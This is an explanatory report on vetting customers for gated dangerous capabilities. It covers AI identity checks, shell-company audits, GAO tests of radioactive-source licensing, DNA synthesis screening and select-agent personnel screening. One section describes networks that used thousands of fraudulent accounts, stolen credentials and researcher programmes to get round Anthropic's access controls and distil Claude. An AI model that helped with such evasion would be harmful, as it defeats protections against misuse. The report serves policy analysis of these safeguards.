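An identity check requires more than the applicant's own written statement. Three of the sellers in GAO's investigation asked for an identity document, and all three accepted a fictitious one. However, the buyer was remote, and at least two of the sellers saw only a copy.

The check on Claude is harder to pass because it requires a physical document and may require a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital IDs, presumably because an image file is easier to alter than a passport. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a privacy policy that took effect on July 8 also lets the company collect a facial geometry template. The template is a set of measurements that software can use to compare the selfie with the photograph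 on the document. Most people finish in under five minutes, and users who fail can try again, since blurred photographs and expired documents often cause failures.

Passing the identity check links the document to the person on camera at that moment, but it can't show who will be typing the prompts a week later. Anthropic's description also includes no figures for how often false documents pass or genuine ones fail.

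Most Claude users never face this check. In June, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the new policy would apply to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, to give them a way to appeal. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a firmer rule, under which the company can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail to do so. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program face an identity check at the start, without any sign of misuse.

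An identity document also gives the developer information beyond the user's name. Anthropic may ban a user after a successful check, for instance because the user is under 18 or created the account in an unsupported location. In October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said they had lost their accounts after verifying. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

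### The shell-company experiment

Identity checks only help if the gatekeeper carries them out. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a field experiment to test whether businesses that set up shell companies check their customers' identities. A shell company does no real business but can hold bank accounts and assets, which makes it useful for hiding who owns money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, requires that investigators be able to trace a shell company to its real owner. In practice, this means the business that forms the company has to ask the customer for identification.

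In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed providers around the world. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. Findley and colleagues count 7,146 approaches to 3,773 providers in more than 170 jurisdictions. (An earlier report, *Global Shell Games* by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, gave slightly higher totals of more than 7,400 emails and 182 countries.)

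The results below use the later count. The third column leaves out the providers that never answered.

| Response | Approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | – |
| Refused the business | 747 | 27% |
| Asked for authenticated photo ID | about 690 | 25% |
| Asked for photo ID without authentication | about 730 | 26% |
| Asked for no photo ID | 616 | 22% |

Only a quarter of replies fully met the standard. Among the providers willing to do business, about a third asked for authenticated identification, slightly more would accept an unauthenticated copy, and 30% asked for no identification.

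The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for identification. The count was about 11 worldwide, more than 25 in offshore financial centres, the places with the worst reputation, and only about 10 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. American providers seldom answered foreign customers, but 274 of the 660 replies from the United States offered a company without asking for identification. A related study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, *Anonymous shell companies* by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries complied less than those in developing countries.

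This count is a better measure of security than the average provider's diligence, because a criminal can keep asking companies until one agrees. The same would apply to gated AI models if several developers sold similar capabilities and one of them vetted customers less strictly.

#### Did signs of risk matter?

The researchers varied the emails to see whether providers treated suspicious customers differently. Some of the fictitious consultants looked harmless, while others had profiles that suggested a corrupt official, a money launderer or someone financing terrorism. The researchers assigned the profiles at random, so any consistent difference in the replies would have come from the profiles.

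Providers answered and asked for identification at much the same rates whether the customer looked safe or dangerous. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) describes two exceptions. Providers were more wary when the profile pointed to terrorist financing, and American providers reacted when the email falsely claimed that the US tax authority enforced the identification rules. The second exception suggests that providers pay more attention to a rule when they think an agency they fear enforces it.

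Banks did a little better in a later experiment by the same researchers. *Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2025) found that banks notice risks linked to a customer's country, though the effects were small.

David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), said in 2019 that customer checks had too often become "a tick-box process". A provider that treats identification as paperwork will file an obvious criminal's passport without questioning the customer.

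New rules did not fix the problem. Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many governments had spent a decade tightening their laws on company ownership. In about 5,400 new approaches, the share of providers offering a company without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share asking for authenticated identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The share refusing rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two groups of providers differed, and the researchers warn against reading much into small changes, but these numbers show no clear improvement.

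The experiment measured whether providers asked for a document, not whether they would have spotted a false one. In effect, 22% of the providers that replied forgot to ask, which an AI developer can prevent by making an automated check compulsory for every applicant. But automation doesn't solve the problem of indifference to risk. Software that compares a face with a passport will pass a worrying applicant as readily as a harmless one, so someone still has to read the rest of the application and be willing to refuse it.

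### Fraudulent accounts at AI developers

The largest known registration frauds against an AI developer aimed to copy its models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from distilling Claude without permission, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around both restrictions with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

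Anthropic made these attributions itself, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges made between May and July. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

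Most of these accounts seem to have faced only an ordinary sign-up, which asked for an email address and a payment method and blocked certain regions. The people behind them used false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also used credentials stolen from genuine customers, which no check on new accounts would stop. Some accounts came through Anthropic's routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups. The company called these the most commonly exploited routes and tightened its verification for them. This is a warning for gated access, because at least one of those routes served people who claimed to be doing security research.

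Anthropic generally requires the document-and-selfie check only after it sees signs of abuse, so the fraudulent users would have faced it later, if at all. The company's two accounts of the networks don't give the number of these users who had to show a document, or how many of those passed. The networks are therefore strong evidence that requiring an email address and a payment card doesn't keep out a determined organisation, but very little evidence about whether document checks do.

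Anthropic also said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, the models it had kept for approved users. The absence of reported attempts is consistent with effective vetting. But Anthropic had been choosing those users largely by institution, so the result can't be credited to identity checks alone, and the company could report only the attempts it noticed.

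A compulsory identity check would probably hinder this kind of fraud more than most. The 3,500 accounts sent 3 million exchanges a day, an average of about 860 each. If every account had required a different person to show a passport on camera, the operators would have had to recruit or impersonate thousands of people. That would have been slow and expensive, and any recruit might have exposed the scheme.

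Identity checks would not stop everyone. Anthropic attributed another campaign, of about 770,000 exchanges through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days, to the Chinese developer Zhipu. A large company could plausibly find 273 people willing to open accounts in their own names. Somebody who wants a model's help with a single break-in or dangerous experiment needs only one account, and may have a valid passport. Identity checks are therefore strongest against misuse that needs many accounts, which may not include the harms developers most fear from cyber and biology models.

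Bans on accounts rather than people have the same limitation. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. Some of the scientists were working on making a virus more transmissible. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Checking an identity document for every new subscription would have made returning harder, but only if the operator had no colleagues willing to lend their names.

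### A verified name with no record behind it

A verified name is useful to a developer even when a search on it turns up nothing and the applicant's intentions remain unknown. It makes bans easier to enforce and gives the police somewhere to start if something goes wrong. Knowing this may also make applicants behave better.

The name may also belong to the wrong person. *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's book on the shell-company experiment, opens with a group in New Zealand that formed companies, some of which other people used to launder money for a Mexican drug cartel. A court convicted a woman of 74 counts of giving a false address, then quickly released her when it became clear she knew nothing of any other crimes. Her name was real, but it didn't identify the people laundering the money. Employers have a related problem with job applicants who use stolen identities.

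In the earlier worked example, ten of the 10,000 applicants would misuse the model. Suppose the developer checks only applicants' names, and all ten have genuine passports and clean records and pass the check as often as everyone else. Misusers then make up one in 1,000 of the people who pass, the same share as among applicants. If half of them would give up rather than show a passport, the share falls to about one in 2,000. That improvement comes entirely from deterring those five, because the check doesn't help the developer identify the other five.

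## Does checking an applicant's institution keep the wrong people out?

A developer that can't judge a stranger's intentions can at least ask who employs them. A university or an established security firm has a reputation that a scandal would damage. It also hires and supervises its staff, so it knows far more about them than a developer could learn from a form. If something goes wrong, there is an organisation to sue, fine or cut off. This is presumably why the stricter AI programmes ask for accreditations, certificates and registry listings.

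This reasoning assumes that the institution is real and does the work it claims to do, since a front company has no reputation to lose. It also assumes that the institution controls whoever uses the access. There is much better evidence on how well gatekeepers spot fake institutions than on how well real institutions control their staff.

### Fictitious companies and radioactive sources

Some of the most useful tests of institutional checks come from American licensing of radioactive sources. Hospitals, builders and oil companies use sealed radioactive material in medical devices and industrial gauges, but terrorists could spread the same material with explosives in a dirty bomb. Buyers therefore need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the many states that have taken over its licensing role. The regulator is supposed to confirm that the applicant is a genuine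 organisation with a use for the material and the staff and premises to keep it safe.

The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks radioactive sources in five categories and classes the first three as dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls categories 1 and 2 much more tightly than category 3. The Government Accountability Office has covertly tested the commission's licensing system three times. Its investigators have also posed as buyers of military technology.

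#### The 2007 test

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how investigators incorporated two companies that did no business. The investigators applied for two licences, one from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and one from a state regulator.

The NRC examiner phoned after nine days to ask for corrections, including a promise to return the company's machines to its office before moving them to a new construction site. The company had no office, but the investigators signed the promise, and the NRC granted the licence about four weeks after they applied. The agency's guidance listed 12 checks for new applicants, such as asking the state whether the business was registered, but examiners who saw nothing suspicious could skip them. The registration check would probably not have helped here, because the investigators really had incorporated the company.

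The state examiner said she would visit the office and storage area before granting a licence. The investigators had neither, so they withdrew the application.

GAO's investigators then altered the NRC licence so that it appeared to allow unlimited purchases, and sent it to two suppliers. Both agreed to ship, though GAO did not buy anything. A representative of one supplier said the company did not check the terms of customers' licences with the NRC.

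The NRC suspended this type of licensing when it learned of the results, and issued extra screening guidance within two weeks. From 2008, its revised guidance required officials to visit applicants they did not already know. The NRC also built databases that let sellers confirm a buyer's licence, and required sellers to confirm licences for categories 1 and 2.

#### The 2016 test

The next test checked whether the new site visits would expose an applicant that plainly should fail. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented an empty unit for each, and applied to three different regulators for category 3 licences. For the purposes of the test, they did nothing to make the units look like working businesses.

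Two of the three regulators turned the companies away. One regulator asked detailed questions about the business that the investigators struggled to answer, and requested a state business licence that they could not produce. Its officials also tried to verify the work history GAO had invented for the company's radiation safety officer, and called the next day to say that they couldn't. The other regulator refused to issue a licence until the site was much closer to operating as a real business, with safe storage installed.

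The third regulator's official handed over a licence at the end of the visit, accepting the company's promise to build the facilities, hire the staff and write the safety procedures later. This regulator had used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two and had earned satisfactory marks in every area at its last NRC review. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. So neither the length of the form nor the official rating matched how closely each regulator checked the applicant.

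The investigators used the genuine licence to get a signed commitment from one seller, then altered the licence and used it to get another from a second seller. The combined amount would have reached category 2, which requires stricter checks that the company had never faced.

The NRC responded with new training and asked regulators to assess their own site visits. In 2019 it revised its guidance to include questions on whether applicants could provide adequate security. It did not require sellers of category 3 sources to confirm licences with the regulator.

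#### The 2022 test

In 2022 GAO investigators used a forged licence instead of applying for a real one. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that they approached two sellers through shell companies. Both sellers accepted the licence, and this time GAO paid for the radioactive material.

NRC (2023) told GAO that it had warned manufacturers and distributors about forged licences and reminded them that they could check a licence with the regulator. It had also sped up work on a rule that would make such checks compulsory for category 3 radioactive material. But by March 2024 the commissioners had split 2–2 on whether to propose the rule, so it did not go ahead. That June, the agency's staff told GAO that they had no further plans to pursue it.

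NRC and GAO disagreed partly about which harms to count. NRC staff had concluded in 2017 that the risk did not justify the cost of compulsory confirmation. The agency mainly considers deaths and direct health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with a large dirty bomb. GAO wanted it to include clean-up costs and the loss of homes and businesses as well. If those losses are counted, a phone call to the regulator before each sale looks inexpensive compared with the possible damage, which Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, estimated at $24 billion to $30 billion even for a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity.

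### Did site visits and confirmation make a difference?

| Test | Licence applications that succeeded | Sellers that agreed to supply | What the regulator changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Paused licensing; introduced visits to unknown applicants; required confirmation of licences for categories 1 and 2 |
| 2016 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | New training; revised guidance on visits |
| 2022 | None attempted | 2 of 2 | Warnings to sellers; the rule on confirmation failed |

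Site visits seem to have helped. The one application that faced no visit succeeded, while three of the four that faced a visit or the prospect of one failed. Five applications are far too few to give a reliable success rate. If the three visits in 2016 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of fictitious companies that pass would run from about 1% to 91%.

The 2016 result also probably makes site visits look more effective than they are. GAO designed the companies to fail, and one still passed. A criminal group intent on getting the material would presumably prepare better, though preparation costs money and leaves evidence, which may deter some people.

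The outcome in 2016 depended on whether the officials asked for proof or accepted promises. An AI developer could do much of this checking remotely, by questioning the applicant about its work on a call and asking previous employers to confirm a named employee's history.

The evidence on confirming documents with their issuer is less direct. Of the six sellers GAO describes across the three tests, five saw an altered or forged licence, and all five agreed to supply. None of the five had a specific duty to contact the regulator, and GAO did not test sales in categories 1 and 2, where sellers do have that duty. So the tests show that sellers miss bad documents when they aren't required to check with the issuer, but they don't measure how well checking works. Checking should work well against these particular tricks, because the regulator would have no record of the forged licence and its records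 wouldn't match the altered ones.

Checking with the regulator would not have stopped the remaining sale, because in 2016 the first seller saw a genuine licence that the regulator would have confirmed. Confirming a document with its issuer protects a gatekeeper only if the issuer did its job properly. Similarly, a security certificate is only about as reliable as the audit behind it, even if an AI developer confirms it with the issuer.

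### The 1918 influenza orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because they sell to researchers worldwide and no regulator licenses most of their customers. As early as 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA using an invented company name and a London house as the delivery address (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

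By the time of the best-known test, the US government had published voluntary guidance advising these companies to verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. A company that found one was supposed to contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution and confirm that the customer had a legitimate research need. That step addresses both halves of the institutional question, since the company asks a real organisation whether it supports a particular person's order.

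In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested whether companies did this. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), placed orders with 38 providers for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. They also ordered fragments encoding the toxin ricin from some of these providers. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee, in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, that the FBI had approved the test. Selling the fragments was legal, although the intact virus is a select agent, meaning US law lets only registered laboratories and screened people handle it.

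The customer should have looked odd. They ordered under a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and falsely claimed to work for a non-profit organisation that did only desk work and had no laboratory. A provider that looked up the organisation could have asked why it needed viral DNA, and one that contacted it might have learned that the customer did not work there.

Of the 38 providers, 36 shipped fragments. Only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It recognised the ricin order and asked for confirmation from a biosafety officer, but then shipped influenza fragments without comment.

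The researchers could not tell how many of the other providers had missed the sequences and how many had recognised them but shipped anyway. The distinction matters for judging customer checks because, under the guidance, providers called the biosafety officer only after finding something worrying. A company with poor sequence screening would never check the institution. An AI developer avoids this particular problem if it vets every applicant before granting access.

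A follow-up removed some of the doubt. The researchers' law enforcement contacts had said they would speak to the providers about the results. Several weeks after those conversations should have taken place, the team sent eight American companies orders that were much easier to recognise. All eight shipped them without verifying the customer's identity, asking for authorisation or reporting the order.

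#### The providers' reply

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders and customers, called the study misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, the consortium said that the companies knew the orders were connected to prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had done both kinds of screening correctly. By this reasoning, approving the orders was not a mistake, because the customer was legitimate.

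This is a serious objection to the study as a test of false acceptance. If a provider shipped an order because it knew MIT researchers were behind it, the provider was right about who they were. But Edison and colleagues describe a customer with an invented name and a non-profit employer, which is hard to reconcile with the consortium's account. Even if the consortium is right, a well-known university's name seems to have been enough to get an order shipped, usually without anyone at the university confirming it. Somebody who falsely claimed a link to the same laboratories might have done just as well.

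The reply also covers only part of the result, because 25 of the 38 providers did not belong to the consortium, and 24 of those shipped. Several members gave the researchers a different explanation, saying they had recognised the sequences but shipped because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. Some added that they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they delayed legal orders to ask for authorisation.

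Covert tests are valuable here because companies describe their own checks more favourably. Epstein and colleagues also cite interviews from around the same time with 18 DNA companies, which reported treating every purchase as potentially dangerous until screening shows otherwise. That account is hard to reconcile with the 36 shipments out of 38.

### How the US rules on DNA orders have changed

The US government tightened its voluntary guidance in October 2023 to recommend that providers verify the legitimacy of anyone ordering a "sequence of concern", broadly one that contributes to disease or toxicity. It also adopted a standard the consortium had used since 2017, under which such sequences should go only to "bona fide" users. The consortium's version listed government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and industrial laboratories, which leaves little room for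 unaffiliated researchers.

A 2024 framework would have given the guidance some force by requiring federally funded scientists, from April 2025, to buy from providers that screened orders and verified the customers behind worrying ones. But providers could qualify by attesting that they complied, and the government had not finished building a way to test them, so it would have relied on their word that they checked customers' institutions.

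President Trump withdrew the framework in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within about three months. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), said that agencies would revise or replace it. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues had still seen no replacement and reported that some researchers were unsure which rules applied. A newer policy covers federally funded science, but Congress would have to act to cover other buyers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want sequences of concern.

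Much of the synthesis industry wants screening to be legally required. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons the issue has gained political momentum. A common rule would stop careful companies from losing business to careless competitors. There is some evidence from France that such a requirement works. Edison and colleagues report that after a French regulation covering certain DNA fragments became widely known in 2024, more of the providers serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had earlier turned down free ones.

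A law alone would not give providers anyone to ask about a customer. Esvelt told the Senate that nobody tells companies which researchers and projects are legitimate. In 2010 the government decided against a list of approved customers, partly because companies would have had to share their customer lists. Edison and colleagues propose that researchers register their need for regulated fragments with the government, so that a provider could confirm the registration instantly. DNA sellers would then have the kind of record that sellers of the most dangerous radioactive sources already have to check. AI developers have no such record for most applicants.

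### When the institution is real

Even a perfect check on an institution doesn't vet the people there who will use the model. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would misuse it, the same rate as for applicants in the earlier worked example, and that a developer approves a genuine firm with 75 users, the most Anthropic allows at its Red Team tier. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 75 would misuse access is 1 − 0.999⁷⁵, or about 7%. Good hiring and supervision should lower that figure, but a developer usually has no way to measure by how much.

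A model can spread beyond approved users when many people hold files they can copy, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA models. In February 2023, Meta announced that it would give the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, approving them case by case. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

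The leak doesn't show that Meta approved fake institutions, because a single approved researcher at a real one, or someone who got the files from that researcher, could have leaked the weights. If Meta had sent the weights to 1,000 people, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why checking affiliations probably couldn't have kept widely shared weights private for long.

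According to similar reports in 2026, somebody offered to sell data that UK Biobank had given to approved institutions. UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on about half a million British volunteers and shares it with approved researchers. If the reports are right, the data got out even though the institutions may have been exactly what they claimed to be. A sale listing alone doesn't show whether a researcher, a colleague or an outside thief was responsible.

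The LLaMA leak is a poor guide to how well gating will work for the models of 2026. Meta could ask websites to remove copies of the weights, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their gated models on computers they control or rent, and users send requests over the internet. If an approved employee shares a login, the developer can disable it after noticing, but can't take back an exploit the model has already written.

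## Does background screening find people who would misuse access?

Even after confirming that an institution is real, a developer knows little about the employees who will use its model. Background screening checks each of them. Since 2003, the United States has screened people who work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins it regulates most tightly. It publishes how many people it refuses each year.

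### How the United States screens laboratory staff

Screening starts with the laboratory. An organisation that wants to hold a select agent registers with the government, describes its building and planned work, and lists the agents and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit, and the organisation gets a certificate only once it meets all the requirements. It normally has to renew the certificate at least every three years. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024. It considered 15 new applications that year, some of which had been waiting since 2019. It approved seven and rejected none. Two applicants withdrew, and six applications were still pending.

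Each person on the list also needs a Security Risk Assessment from the FBI. Applicants fill in a form and give their fingerprints, and the FBI searches federal databases on crime, immigration and terrorism. Two laws passed in 2001 and 2002 set the grounds for refusal. They appear in NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. The FBI looks for anyone who:

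- has been convicted of, or is under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive or uses illegal drugs
- is in the country unlawfully, or is a citizen of a state that sponsors terrorism and not a permanent US resident
- has a court or similar finding of mental incapacity, or a committal to a mental institution
- left the armed forces with a dishonourable discharge
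- is reasonably suspected by a federal agency of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of working for a foreign power.

Only the last of these directly concerns the harm the system is meant to prevent. The others are signs of general unreliability, or of a link to a hostile state. The National Research Council explained in 2009 that the mental-health ground does not apply to people who have depression or bipolar disorder, or who seek treatment or enter hospital voluntarily.

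The FBI has no discretion once it finds one of these grounds. A conviction from 30 years ago counts as much as one from last year. In 2009, an appeal could only correct factual errors. The National Research Council recommended letting appeals consider the circumstances as well.

Approval now lasts three years, down from five in 2009. NSABB had worried that an approved person could commit a serious crime between renewals without programme staff finding out. It then learned that the FBI gets an automatic alert when an approved person is arrested and fingerprinted, and that the FBI had begun rechecking approved people against its databases about every six months.

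The program puts the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, in a group called Tier 1. Federal rules issued in 2012 added a suitability assessment for people who work with these agents. The laboratory must judge whether each person is trustworthy, both before and after granting access, and must give staff a way to report concerns about themselves or their colleagues. The rules leave much of the method to the laboratory. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organisations were approved for Tier 1 agents.

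### What a low refusal rate means

The Federal Select Agent Program refused 16 people in 2022, 17 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. It had 8,599 people with current assessments in 2023 and 8,902 in 2024. Annual refusals ranged from 10 to 30 between 2015 and 2023.

The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and refused 18 people, so refusals made up about 0.4% of decisions. The approvals include renewals, and people who work at several laboratories can count more than once. Of those refused, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one was refused on the mental-health ground. None was refused on suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Four people appealed, and all four lost.

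These figures count people with disqualifying records, which may have little to do with how many applicants would have misused a pathogen. Suppose five people with clean records want to steal one. They might all apply and pass, or having to give the FBI their fingerprints might deter them all. The FBI would refuse the same 18 people either way, even though the check would stop none of the five in the first case and all of them in the second.

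NSABB interpreted a refusal rate below 1% in the more reassuring way, as evidence that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people before the FBI checked them, or that the check was deterring them. As the National Research Council argued later that year, neither conclusion follows from the numbers alone.

Data on thefts help a little more. In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping problems. If none of the 8,902 approved people misused their access that year, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the misuse rate of about one in 3,000 people a year. This is encouraging, but screening may not be the reason, because known attacks by laboratory staff were also very rare before it began. The reports also depend on laboratories noticing that something is missing, which is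 harder with living organisms than with nuclear material because organisms multiply and nobody can count them exactly.

Screening also works only if unscreened people can't reach the agents. In the mid-2000s, inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments audited registered laboratories and found weaknesses in how some controlled access and tracked their stocks. The program now inspects laboratories regularly, sometimes without warning. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and suspended no registrations.

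### The case of Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and at least 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, acting alone, had sent them. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and one of the country's leading anthrax researchers. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

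In 2009 a federal judge authorised nine outside specialists, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental-health history and look for lessons on preventing another attack. The group, called the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, published its findings in March 2011. The table draws on two news reports about the findings, CBS News' *Panel* and Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011).

| Warning sign | Who knew or could have found out | What happened |
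|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric treatment from 1978, two years before the Army laboratory hired him | His psychiatrists, and the Army if it had asked, because he had signed several privacy waivers | He left the history off his annual medical forms |
| The name of an early psychiatrist | Background investigators, because he put her name on disclosure forms | They never interviewed her or read her records |
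| Break-ins at the buildings of a sorority that obsessed him | Probably no one in authority, because the police never caught him | A search of criminal records would have found nothing |
| Emotional and physical decline in his last months at the laboratory | Many of his colleagues | They did not report it |

The panel concluded that he would have lost his security clearance, and therefore his access to anthrax, if the Army had known about his history. According to its report, as quoted by Good Morning America, the information was "readily available in the medical record" had anyone pursued it. One of the panel's 14 recommendations, according to The Washington Times (2011), was that employers should examine medical records more closely and make consent to release them a condition of a security clearance. The panel also wanted background investigators to be better trained to recognise warning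 signs and follow them up.

A records search like the FBI's would probably not have stopped Ivins. He had no known conviction, and voluntary psychiatric treatment was not a ground for refusal. He kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the letters until November 2007, more than four years after the select-agent program began, so the FBI presumably passed him in its Security Risk Assessment while its agents were looking for the attacker. The Army granted him a new security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks.

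### How much the case proves

The FBI traced the anthrax spores to a flask that Ivins had created and looked after. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and, in its full report, called the link to the flask "not as conclusive as stated" by the Department of Justice. The committee concluded, in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), that the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's explanation but did not rule out other sources. For example, the same mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility that investigators had not explored thoroughly.

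The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt. It examined only the science, not the witnesses, emails or other parts of the criminal case. The FBI replied that science alone rarely solves cases and that its conclusion was based on the whole investigation, according to Arab News.

Some of Ivins's colleagues still believed in 2011 that he was innocent. His case supports deeper screening only if he was guilty. If he was innocent, he was a troubled man who handled anthrax for more than 20 years without attacking anyone, and refusing him access would have been a false rejection.

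The behavioural panel could not settle his guilt either. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had proposed the panel. The FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses, though the members volunteered their time and Saathoff said no agency had reviewed or altered the report before it was complete. More importantly, the panel already knew whom it was studying. It could pick out the warning signs in 30 years of one man's history, but it could not tell how many other scientists had similar histories and never hurt anyone.

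The investigation also produced a serious false alarm. Several people told the FBI that they suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory until 1999. He'd had access to the same strain of anthrax and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it, although an infection explained the prescriptions. The public learned in 2002 that he was a suspect. The FBI eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. In June 2008 he won a $4.6 million settlement over leaks about him.

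### Can tests predict misconduct?

After the FBI named Ivins, the US government considered requiring every select-agent laboratory to run a personnel reliability programme. These programmes began in nuclear and chemical weapons work and can include polygraphs, psychological and drug tests, credit checks, medical reviews and continued monitoring. NSABB and the National Research Council both studied the idea in 2009. NSABB advised against making the programmes compulsory nationwide because it found very little evidence that the extra tests could identify insiders who posed a threat. It also feared the programmes would drive good researchers away.

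The National Research Council went through the tests in more detail. It already doubted the polygraph, for the base-rate reasons given in its earlier report, and found problems with the alternatives:

- **Integrity tests** ask about honesty and attitudes to theft. They do predict ordinary misconduct at work, such as stealing and absenteeism, but no research had linked the results to the kinds of betrayal that worry security agencies. Someone who would help steal laboratory equipment might well refuse to help a terrorist.
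- **Personality tests** can identify some mental disorders. But studies of imprisoned terrorists had found that mental illness was no more common among them than in the general population.
- **Credit checks** have no obvious pass mark, since many honest students are deeply in debt. Motives also change. Money was the only motive for 74% of the known American spies who started in the 1980s, but for only 7%, or one person, of those who started after 1990.
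- **Drug tests** might reveal something about a person's judgement, but the committee had too little information to say that they would significantly reduce the insider threat.

These findings mostly concern a different kind of screening from the one the behavioural panel discussed, so they conflict with the panel less than they seem to. The panel did not claim that a test could have singled out Ivins, and none of its members believed there is a typical bioterrorist profile, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The panel's most convincing criticism was that investigators had a psychiatrist's name and never contacted her. Following up a lead that an applicant has supplied takes fairly little work and requires no theory of what bioterrorists are like.

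The main disagreement is about how much private information to demand from everyone. Medical records might reveal someone like Ivins, but they would also reveal many harmless people with psychiatric histories. If one in 20 of the 8,902 people approved in 2024 had a history worth investigating, officials would have about 445 cases to look into, and probably none would involve a future attacker. Some people might also avoid treatment, or hide it as Ivins did, if they knew an employer would read their records.

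#### Supervision and reports from colleagues

People accused or convicted in several major American spying and terrorism cases had passed background screening, which was one reason to look beyond it. NSABB wanted laboratories to rely more on engaged leaders and on staff who take responsibility for one another's conduct. The National Research Council also recommended a culture of trust and responsibility, according to the Online Ethics Center.

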